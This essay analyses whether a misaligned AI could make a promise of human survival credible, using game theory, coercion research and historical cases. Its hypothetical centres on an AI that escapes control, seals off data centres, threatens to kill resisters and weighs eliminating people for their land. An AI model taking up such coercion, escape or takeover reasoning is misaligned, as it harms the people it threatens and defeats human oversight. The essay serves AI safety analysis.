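# Whether a misaligned AI could make promises of human survival credible

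## What would a promise of survival have to do?

An artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human survival might need something from people, such as their surrender, their labour or their permission to leave a sealed computer. It might promise to let them live in return. AI safety researchers need to know whether anything could make that promise credible, but most of the relevant theory predates their field. Besieging armies and kidnappers have always had to persuade people that giving in would spare them, and economists and political scientists worked out why this is hard while studying nuclear strategy and the causes of war.

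Suppose an AI has escaped its developer's control and runs on several data centres that it has closed to human staff. It cannot yet defeat everyone, because governments can still bomb the data centres and its replacement chips come from factories where people work. It announces that people who stop resisting will live, and that it will kill those who continue.

The AI has practical reasons to want people to believe the first half of that message. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling pointed out that brute force achieves only what needs no collaboration. A policeman can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail he uses a hold that hurts until the man complies. An AI that depends on staffed factories also needs people to cooperate. Even a beaten enemy with nothing to supply can offer to stop fighting. In a passage that the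 blog Isegoria reprinted as *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling recalls that Japan could no longer win the Second World War but could still inflict more losses before it was defeated, and that the United States wanted a Japanese government able to order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender.

Weaker AIs have more to gain from a bargain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a young AI that is indifferent to humans and that people could still shut down. The AI asks people to let it grow into a superintelligence and offers them a share of the universe's resources in exchange. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the safety group Redwood Research, considers misaligned systems with at most about a 1% chance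 of winning significant control of the future. Such a system can expect its makers to replace it soon with a more capable model that may not share its goals, so it has few good alternatives to a deal.

### Two kinds of AI, one message

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and humanity at large do not share. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. This excludes cases where the AIs buy that power from humans in deals they largely keep.

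Two kinds of misaligned AI could send the message in the example. An *eliminator* intends to kill or displace all humans once it can do so safely, whatever it says now. A *restrained AI* would keep a promise to let humans live.

People can know that an AI is misaligned without knowing which kind of misaligned AI it is. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. A reply to that post puts the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, and the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. Redwood Research's notes on fatalities accept that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion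 by less than a month, and even a very faint motive could be enough for an AI to accept that delay. The notes put the probability of such a motive at perhaps 85%. Their overall guess is that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time and would kill about half of all people in expectation. One commenter put the chance of an AI caring about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. All of these numbers are guesses, and the gap between 85% and 15% suggests how little anyone can infer about an AI's type from its misalignment.

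Redwood Research also thinks a faint motive to spare humans would do little to prevent killings that help the AI win, or that help it keep power while humans can still threaten it. A promise of survival needs the motive to hold in those cases. Schelling reports similar reasoning in the early war creed of the Mongols, who held that the defeated could never be friends and had to die for the victor's safety.

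An AI could restrain itself out of self-interest, without caring about people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, and argues that even then misalignment and an enormous power advantage do not guarantee catastrophe, because the AI's behavior depends on its incentives. The definition therefore covers restraint from self-interest as well as from sympathy, though whether those incentives would last after the AI had won is a separate question.

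The word "live" is also ambiguous. An AI could boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies. Redwood Research's notes treat both as smaller sacrifices for the AI than preserving the Earth. They count uploading a person, or rewiring their brain to approve of the AI, as a death if the person would object on reflection. A promise of survival would have to settle such cases in advance, because the AI would be interpreting the terms afterwards.

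### A threat needs an assurance

Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, that coercion requires both a threat and an assurance that those who comply will come to no harm. "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also hears "And if you stop I won't." If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. In one of Schelling's examples, which he takes from Herodotus, Persian envoys had instructions to promise the Ionian cities no reprisals if they deserted their allies, and to threaten them with slavery and confiscation if they fought and lost.

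Missing assurances may explain some modern failures of coercion. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, ask why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker states whose leaders have every reason to take its threats seriously. They cite the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack even if it complied. Saddam Hussein likewise had little reason to give way before the 2003 invasion if he thought the United States would remove him anyway. People who believe the AI in the example is an eliminator are in the same position, and their best course may be to strike the data centres sooner. Schelling noticed this effect in discussions of surprise attack. An enemy who expects to be attacked regardless has more reason to do what the threat was meant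 to prevent, and to do it quickly.

The AI's demand is also of the harder sort. Schelling separated deterrence, which tells an opponent not to start something, from what he called compellence, which tells him to do something. A deterrent assurance proves itself daily, because the opponent stays back and nobody shoots. An order to retreat a mile comes with an assurance that there will be no order to retreat a second mile, and the one who retreats learns whether that was true only after giving up the ground. "Stop resisting" is an order of this kind. (Greater power makes matters worse, since it strengthens the threat and weakens the assurance.)

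Promises and threats also have to be carried out under opposite conditions. The lecture notes *Credible commitments* define a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit one who acts in accordance with them. A threat therefore burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds, and by then the maker already has what it wanted.

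### The promise as a two-step game

A simple game shows the difficulty precisely. Humans move first and either comply or resist. If they comply, the AI then keeps or breaks its promise. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Humans resist | 20 | 70 |
| Humans comply, the AI keeps its word | 60 | 99 |
| Humans comply, the AI breaks its word | 0 | 100 |

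Game theorists solve such a game backwards, from the last move to the first. Once people have disarmed, the AI gets 99 if it keeps its promise and 100 if it breaks it, so it breaks it. People foresee this and expect to get 0 if they comply and 20 if they resist, so they resist. The AI ends with 70 and humans with 20, although both would have got more if people had complied and the AI had kept its promise.

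This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identified it as one of only two ways fully rational states can end up at war even when there is a settlement both prefer. The other is private information that each side has an incentive to misrepresent. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs of roughly human power.

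The AI loses 29 points here because nobody can trust it to forgo one, so a way to bind itself would be worth up to 29 points to it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds a similar loss in a two-period model. Humans can halt the development of a more capable AI after the first period, and they do so whenever the later bargain would leave them with less than they have now. Some of these halts prevent gains that both sides could have shared. If the AI could commit itself in the first period to a later division, the wasteful halts would disappear.

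Much of the difficulty in making the promise credible comes from the order of moves. In the simplest of Thompson's models, the AI first chooses whether to buy or steal the zinc it wants, and humans can then punish theft. An AI that expects punishment buys the zinc. In the promise game, humans lay down their weapons before the AI chooses whether to keep its promise, so they can't punish it for breaking its word.

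The last row of the table is different for a restrained AI. If it would get only 95 from breaking its word, because it cares slightly about people or because it would lose something elsewhere, it keeps its word. Humans who knew this would comply and get 60. But both kinds of AI make the same announcement, so humans can't tell from it which kind they face.

### Binding and convincing

To make the promise credible, a mechanism therefore has to do two jobs, one at each move of the game. It is *binding* if, when the time comes to keep the promise, breaking it is impossible or worse for the AI than keeping it. It is *convincing* if it gives humans good reason to believe that the AI is bound. A speech that makes people believe this without giving them good reason to is merely persuasive. It may well get them to comply, particularly if resistance looks so hopeless that a little belief is enough,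 but it doesn't protect them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's promise could be binding and still fail to convince humans. In their example, a laboratory is negotiating with its own AI while a reckless competitor is two months from building another, which would kill the humans and destroy the first AI. Both parties badly want a deal. Even if the AI really can bind itself, the humans cannot tell its promise from a lie, or from an honest mistake by the AI about what it will do once it is far more intelligent. They compare the AI to an honest used-car dealer in a town full of crooked ones, who cannot get a better price for sound cars because buyers cannot tell that he is honest. They think a real AI would more likely resemble a dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

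In Libya the reverse happened. Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, and he received them before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. It is debatable whether he had good reason to believe the assurances or only wanted to, but he did believe them. The United States intervened militarily against his government in 2011, and Cebul and colleagues say that it arguably broke its word.

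### A promise with no end date

A promise of human survival has to be kept indefinitely, whereas most human agreements come to an end. Once a borrower has repaid a loan, for example, the lender no longer needs to trust him. Redwood Research's notes count deaths as extinction only if they come within 300 years of a takeover. That cut-off is sensible for a forecast, but a promise that lapsed after 300 years would protect everyone now alive and leave their descendants unprotected from then on.

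Good behavior over time is also weak evidence that an AI will keep its promise. An AI that intends to eliminate humans but still needs the factories behaves just as a restrained AI does, so ten peaceful years are little evidence about the eleventh if the AI no longer needs them by then. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* makes the related point that humans can probably verify an AI's restraint from takeover only in retrospect. For ordinary deals, Redwood Research suggests putting the AI's payment in escrow and releasing it when better tools can show whether the AI kept its side. That works because humans still hold the payment. In a surrender, humans hand over their side on the first day, and a breach might leave nobody to judge whether the AI kept its promise.

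A promise of survival would also have to hold for the AI's successors, because an AI can copy itself, retrain itself or build a replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the weaker AI and its smarter later version roughly as two different people. They note that few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four, though they warn against relying on the comparison. Even an AI that meant its promise might fail to build a successor that would keep it. Redwood Research doubts that an early AI could reliably pass its goals on to a successor, since its own makers had failed to give it theirs and it would have to work in secret. After a takeover it would no longer need secrecy, but the technical problem might remain.

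The mechanism must therefore constrain an AI that may one day outthink the mechanism's builders. Mohseni concludes that a commitment device is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage over the AI. In the example, they lose that leverage once they do what the AI asks.

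## Why is it harder for a stronger party to promise restraint?

Suppose the AI in the data centres builds a large force of armed drones. Its threat becomes easier to believe, because it is now more likely to win a fight and would lose less in one. But its promise to spare people who surrender becomes harder to believe, because it will still have both advantages if it later wants their land or wants them gone.

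In Cebul and colleagues' theory of coercion, extra power makes the target fear the threat more but trust the promise of restraint less. Theory alone can't settle whether the target becomes more likely to give in, because that depends on whether its fear grows faster than its trust shrinks. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the problem the assurance dilemma. A coercer could reassure its target by giving up the means to carry out the threat, but then the target would have no reason to fear the threat.

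Pauly argues that a coercer that already has what it wanted may still want to punish an enemy, either to weaken it further or to make an example of it. In 1975, after Cambodia had seized an American ship, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even once the crew's release was secure, so that others would take note. Many theorists have instead assumed that promises of restraint are automatically credible, because punishment takes effort and resources and seems to gain the coercer nothing once its demands are met. That reasoning also becomes weaker as the coercer gets stronger. Killing people who have disarmed might take an AI very little effort, while the land and energy it would gain are worth as much as before.

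A coercer that gains strength by recruiting allies may also be unable to restrain them. In 1757 a French general agreed terms of surrender with the British garrison of Fort William Henry. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column anyway. An AI that won with the help of other AIs would have to guarantee their restraint as well as its own.

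### A survey about China

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested their theory on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In it, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. Experts in the story interpret this as a threat of provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

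The researchers varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another island chain, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to act on its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to keep challenging American forces even if the United States gave in. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

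| Average change in | When China is stronger | When China has a record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | about 0 |
| Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

As the theory predicts, greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

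Power still helped China overall, since respondents who faced a stronger China were less willing to resist. The researchers estimated that lower trust in China's assurance made respondents more willing to resist, but greater fear of its threat had a larger effect in the opposite direction. They add that the overall effect could reverse in other crises. The median respondent thought China was as likely as not to act on its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more believable. If an AI had already killed people who resisted it, nobody would doubt its threat, and more power would mostly reduce trust in its assurances.

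These effects are small. China's relative power explained less than 1% of the variation in how much respondents trusted its assurance. The respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, though the researchers expect that leaders would react in the same direction, only more or less strongly. The worst outcome in the story was pressure on American forces, and people who feared extinction might react much more strongly to a small doubt.

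A survey like this measures whether people believe a promise, not whether they are right to believe it. Respondents showed no sign of giving a record of restraint less credit when China was the stronger side. Giving a stronger AI's record the same credit could be a serious mistake, because an AI that intended to eliminate people would also behave well for as long as it needed them.

Strong states have sometimes managed to reassure their neighbours. Cebul and colleagues point to Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and committed Germany to a series of treaties. They credit this policy, which his successors reversed, with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades.

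### Why weak states resist

Strong states have a poor record at coercion. In the counts Pauly collects, American threats succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. By another count, stronger coercers in general got what they demanded only 36% of the time.

Disbelieved assurances may explain only part of this. The political scientist Todd Sechser also points to the target's reputation. A state that gives in may invite more demands, so a weak state may fight a losing war to show that it won't give in easily. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that challengers could compensate targets for this damage to their reputation with side payments or smaller demands, but that strong challengers tend to underestimate the damage. In the model Sechser develops in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, more powerful coercers also make larger, riskier demands, and so may be no more likely to win without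 a fight.

Sechser's main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack and demanded a naval base, several islands and a change to the border. He thought the Finns would not dare to fight and hardly reduced his demands. They refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months Finland sued for peace and gave up more territory than Stalin had originally asked for, but the war had killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

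Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation for such refusals, which is that the target resists because it expects further demands whatever it does. They cite research on Mao's decision to enter the Korean War in 1950. Once American troops had crossed the 38th parallel, Mao concluded that war with the United States was inevitable and dismissed its promises of restraint. This explanation fits an AI better than Sechser's does, because people who expect to die whatever they do have a reason to resist now but no later disputes in which a reputation for toughness would help them.

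Both explanations imply that coercers should do better when they can't easily come back for more. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) found that they do, using a data set of more than 200 coercive threats. The finding is a correlation, and Cebul and colleagues report that Sechser accepts it can't prove that belief in the assurance made the difference. The finding is still discouraging for an AI that wants people to trust it. Distance, for example, limits what armies can do, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent in a conflict with AIs, whose data centres may be in human cities.

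### How Libya came to believe

Libya shows how hard it can be for a very strong party to make its promise of restraint believable. Talks about Libya's weapons programmes began in March 2003, just before the United States invaded Iraq. Gaddafi's son later said his father suspected a trap, in which Libya would give up its only deterrent and get nothing for it. The invasion made the American threat much more credible, but Libya kept importing nuclear equipment until late that year.

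Pauly argues that the Americans and the British overcame this suspicion in three ways. They had already separated their demands, tying United Nations sanctions to the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing and American sanctions to the weapons, so that Libya could settle one dispute and get some relief. They kept out parties that might wreck a deal, including the Israeli government and hardliners in Washington. And they showed Libya how much they already knew, so that it could confess without giving them new grounds for an attack.

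In October 2003 the United States and Britain seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They took the evidence privately to Libya's intelligence chief instead of announcing the find. Gaddafi's son said this discretion convinced his father that the two countries were not looking for a pretext for war. President Bush then sent a personal message. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December, Gaddafi hesitated again, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the phone reassuring him. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme.

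Pauly admits there is less direct evidence of how Libya's leaders interpreted these signals than of how the Americans and British sent them. The signals were also better evidence against an immediate attack than against a later one, because a government that planned to attack after Libya had disarmed would also have kept the seizure secret.

In 2006 Britain put its assurance in writing, in a joint letter that ruled out the use of force against Libya's territory or political independence. The letter did not prevent the intervention of 2011, in which British and American aircraft helped to overthrow Gaddafi. Pauly compared several memoirs of the White House debate before the intervention and found that the 2003 bargain hardly came up. Officials were worried about an imminent massacre of civilians. Bush and Blair may have meant what they told Gaddafi, but neither was in office by 2011, and nothing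 they had said tied the hands of those who were. (Keeping the programme might not have saved him, since Libya had struggled for decades to make it work.)

A frightening enough threat can sometimes work without an assurance. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, when American armies were on two of its borders and the United States was making no effort to reassure it. Pauly concedes that this largely contradicts the theory of the assurance dilemma. But Iran continued part of the work in secret, so the threat only delayed the program and drove some of it into hiding. People who surrendered to an AI out of terror alone might well keep resisting in secret too, and the AI would have reason to expect this.

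### When one side is still growing stronger

Libya faced a country that was already far stronger. An AI may be weak today and overwhelmingly powerful in a few years, which makes its promise even harder to believe. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war*, and later the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a shift in power can leave two states unable to keep any settlement they both prefer to war.

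Suppose humans and an AI are in dispute over a stake worth 1 in total, and war would cost each side 0.1. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to them. In a few years they would win with probability only 0.05. (These numbers too are invented.)

| | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' chance of winning a war | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| What war is worth to humans | 0.5 | −0.05 |
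| What war is worth to the AI | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| The most the AI would leave humans to avoid war | 0.7 | 0.15 |

If humans took 0.6 and the AI took 0.4, both would do better than by fighting today. But the AI would abandon this split once it could get 0.85 from a war. It would then leave humans at most 0.15, and possibly nothing, since by then they would lose more by fighting than by accepting nothing. People who foresee this will fight now, because fighting now gets them 0.5 and waiting gets them at most 0.15 later.

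By the same arithmetic, the declining side prefers to fight whenever its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the fall is 0.55 and the combined losses are 0.2.

A generous first payment from the AI can't make up for how little humans can expect afterward. Suppose the stake is an income of 1 a year, fighting now is worth 0.5 a year to humans, and the AI offers them the whole income for the first year. After that, they can expect at most 0.15 a year. Over two years, peace brings them 1.15 and war 1.0, so they accept. Over three years, peace brings 1.3 and war 1.5, so they do better by fighting, and the gap widens every year after that. A promise of survival has to cover far more than three years.

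The AI would give up at most 15% of the Earth's resources to avoid a war, and it could probably avoid one by giving less. If it really would leave people the 15%, they would have a good reason to prefer peace. Arguably, that share would be enough to keep everyone alive, while a war might kill them all, so people should value it at much more than 0.15.

Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that scholars overrate the danger of power shifts because rising states have strong incentives to reassure the states they are overtaking. The AI in the example has such an incentive, since a war today would leave it with only 0.3. But an eliminator has the same incentive, so an AI's wish to reassure people does not show that it will spare them.

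### Goldstein's remedies and their limit

Goldstein expects power shifts between AIs and humans to be large and fast. AIs improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they increasingly help build better AIs. A fast shift leaves the declining side little time to find allies or reach an agreement. Sudden jumps may be the most dangerous, since Fearon has argued that rational parties can often manage a gradual shift by bargaining. An AI that expects humans to attack before it outgrows them also has a reason to strike first.

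Some bargains themselves shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are agreements on whether humans may switch an AI off and on whether it may improve itself. Whichever side gives way becomes weaker in the next negotiation. Surrender is an extreme case, because it could move humans from the first column of the table to the second on the day they lay down their weapons.

Goldstein's most direct remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit AIs' ability to improve other AIs. In the example, a cap that kept humans' later chance of winning at 0.45 would allow them up to 0.55 in a later bargain, which might be enough to make waiting worthwhile. But people can only impose a cap on AIs they still control. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans. AIs that would lose valuable trade in a war have more reason to avoid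 one, at least until they can make everything they need themselves. Better measurement of AI capabilities would help the two sides agree on who would win, but it would not stop the stronger side from reopening the deal later.

Other proposals draw on how wars stay limited. Schelling observed that enemies often stop at conspicuous lines that both can recognise, such as a river or the use of poison gas. Many of these limits hold because each side can answer a breach in kind. But AIs might have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing human ones. Goldstein therefore suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster that humans would destroy in retaliation. Goldstein would also let AIs take part in democratic institutions, because democracies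 almost never go to war with one another. Nobody knows whether that pattern would extend to AIs.

Caps, trade and retaliation all work by keeping up either the humans' chance of winning a war or the AI's losses from fighting one. In the example, these are 0.05 and 0.1, which add up to the 0.15 that the AI might leave people. Both shrink as the gap in power widens, so Goldstein limits the argument to AIs of roughly human power and says that such models don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". An AI that far ahead would give up almost nothing to avoid a war with humans.

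## Would the AI have a reason to keep its word after it has won?

Once people have disarmed, the AI no longer has to fear a war with them. Self-interest could still make it keep its promise, but only if living people are worth more to it than whatever it would gain by killing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argue that a misaligned AI's promises of human survival would not be credible. They doubt that an AI would value keeping its word for its own sake, and they see no practical reason for a superintelligence to honour a deal it made when it was weak. People benefit from keeping promises when they expect to deal with each other again. But a superintelligence, they argue, would need nothing more from humans, who could not punish it for cheating them, so it would not give up even a small amount of its resources to keep its word.

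They cite the treaties that European colonists made with Native American peoples and broke once those peoples could no longer resist. They add that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, so a great difference in power doesn't always lead to betrayal.

The claim about punishment is hard to dispute, since an AI that people could still punish would not really have won. Whether the AI would need anything more from people is an economic question, and Thompson disagrees on that point.

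### Reasons to tax people instead of robbing them

In the simplest case of Thompson's model, the AI buys its zinc from humans because they can punish theft. The threat works only if humans would be worse off letting the theft go than punishing it, because otherwise the AI knows they will tolerate it. The later cases remove this protection, as a surrender would, and weaken the humans' position step by step.

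In the second case, several AIs are too strong for humans to punish, and each controls its own territory. If one takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. An AI may therefore do better by skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay.

In the third case there is only one AI and people have nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler secure enough to tax a whole economy has an "encompassing interest" in its output. The AI may prefer taxing people to plundering them, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, and the AI would then collect less in every later year.

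The second and third cases lead to the same condition. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything now, T what it gains each year from taxing (or skimming), and s what it gains each year after a plunder. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. The AI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1: a gain next year is worth δ times as much to the AI as the same gain today. The two policies are then worth

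- taxing forever: T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)
- plundering now: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), or

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. Plundering gets the AI 70 more than taxing this year, but 25 less every year after that. The condition becomes 95δ ≥ 70, so the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.74. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 to the AI and plundering is worth 145. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

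Such an AI might even want to bind itself. Human rulers have sometimes accepted limits on their own power so that their subjects would feel safe investing. Thompson suggests that an AI could gain in the same way from a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share.

The fourth case gives the AI only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing no more than they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do this if βE is at least I, where E is what the trade is worth to it, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and β is its patience over the time it waits for delivery. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. It solves part of the trust problem, because the AI moves first and people don't have to believe anything it says. But the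 game ends when people deliver the zinc, and a promise of survival has to hold after that.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and humans can neither punish it nor flee from it. Life under a patient AI could still be grim. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning describes a slave owner who gives slaves food and medical care to keep them productive. A tax collector also has no use for people who consume more than they produce, so this motive alone wouldn't protect the very old or the badly ill.

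### When the land is worth more than the people

In Thompson's model, an AI that plunders people leaves them on their land, where they produce less than before. The model doesn't cover an AI that eliminates people and uses the land itself, but a small extension does. Let s now stand for what the AI gets each year from the land and energy that people used, once they are gone. This isn't necessarily less than T.

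If it is 40, with S and T as before, the condition becomes 60δ ≥ 70, which would require an impossible δ of at least 1.17. The AI gains 70 more than taxing would bring in the first year and 10 more in every later year, so it has no reason to wait.

| Yearly gain after taking everything | δ needed for the AI to prefer taxing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.17 |

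Since δ is always below 1, no AI meets the condition in the last two rows. Even at 25, where people are still worth more than their land, the AI spares them only if it is very patient.

If the yearly gain from elimination is above 30, a more patient AI has a stronger incentive to choose elimination over taxing. With a yearly gain of 40, an AI with a δ of 0.9 values elimination at 460 and taxing at 300. At a δ of 0.99, the values are 4,060 and 3,000, so the gap grows from 160 to 1,060.

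The effect is clearest if killing people causes the AI large losses. Suppose that fighting and sabotage turn the first year's gain of 100 into a loss of 20. Taxing is then better only if δ is *below* about 0.83. An impatient AI would put up with people to avoid the first-year loss, while a patient one would accept the loss for the sake of its gains in all the later years. Thompson expects restraint because a digital mind has a long future to think about, but here a long future is a reason to expect less restraint.

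Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution, and they might pay it to stop. Such a payment assumes that people still own something the AI wants and cannot just take. A contributor to the forum discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that when the weaker side has no leverage, the stronger side can offer as little as a painless death in return for not fighting back.

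### Many small trades

Another group of proposals tries to make peace so profitable that neither side wants to end it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. (This is the Goldstein whose remedies for power shifts included such rights, here writing with a law professor.)

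They begin with present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. The developer gains by switching off or retraining a misaligned AI, and the AI gains by disabling the people who would do so. Their payoffs, which are illustrative, are these:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

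Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because if the AI broke it there might be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps no people left to sue. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in exchange for designing a vaccine. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Attacking is still the best response to an opponent who attacks, so the law must also help each side expect the other not to attack.

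Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades are needed before peace becomes the better choice. That holds only if the AI is patient. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year away at about 80% of the same gain today. That requirement isn't very demanding, particularly if there are many trades a day.

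Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that an AI that attacks gets a total payoff of 5,000, no matter when it attacks. A real AI would keep what it had already earned from trade, so it would compare the 5,000 with the value of the trades still to come. With the model's numbers, ten thousand past trades would not protect people if the AI expected fewer than 1,667 more. The second assumption, which Salib and Goldstein state, is that trade has no fixed end.

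The 5,000 is also all the attacker ever gets, as if production stopped after the attack. An AI that had taken the world's land and power stations would go on producing. If that brought it an extra 3 in the time one trade takes, the total gains from trade would never catch up with those from attack. The extension of Thompson's model has the same problem.

The two cite research on human conflicts as evidence that trade keeps the peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had similar abilities, and neither side could have replaced the other's workers with something cheaper, so the findings are weak evidence about a case in which one side can.

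Salib and Goldstein similarly limit their claim to "moderate-power" AIs, which might win a war against humans but would run a real risk in fighting one. They write that giving rights to an AI that could win without risk would make no difference, because "we are dead either way". They also admit that rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful AI kept the peace only until it had used its earnings to gain overwhelming power. They would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and give them no general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

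Salib and Goldstein's proposal might well keep the AI in the data centres trading while it still needs staffed factories. After a surrender, whether it kept trading would depend on what people had left to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI might buy land or materials from people to avoid destroying those resources in a war, but only until it owned them. After that, people would have only their work to offer.

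### How long would human labour be worth buying?

People could still find work even if the AI were better than them at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the slower accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to look after its server racks, if doing that work itself would take computing time away from the search.

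Comparative advantage doesn't disappear as the AI becomes more capable. It can even grow, because the AI's time becomes more valuable. But the theory only compares trading with being left alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that this doesn't rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking its property. The example of the lawyer and the accountant leaves out that option, because the lawyer has no right to the accountant's house.

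In *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage doesn't imply that people could use the sunlight reaching the Earth to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than it could produce itself. He gives that sunlight an illustrative price of $77. He compares people to horses, which could still pull carts after engines arrived. Buying their hay was not always profitable, though, and owners sent some of them to glue factories.

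Salib and Goldstein accept this limit and say that whether it applies depends on which resource the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can hire them and pay them in food or energy. If it is short of energy, people are competing with it for what it needs most, and its best course is to seize the power supply and let them starve.

Land shows how hard the second case would be. Farms and pasture take up about a third of the world's land, or around 6,000 square metres per person. Solar panels over that area would supply, very roughly, 30 to 60 kilowatts on average, enough to run a couple of dozen of today's AI chips. To be worth keeping on those terms, a person would have to do more for the AI than those chips could. (An AI could probably feed people from much less land, which would lower the bar. Better chips would raise it again.)

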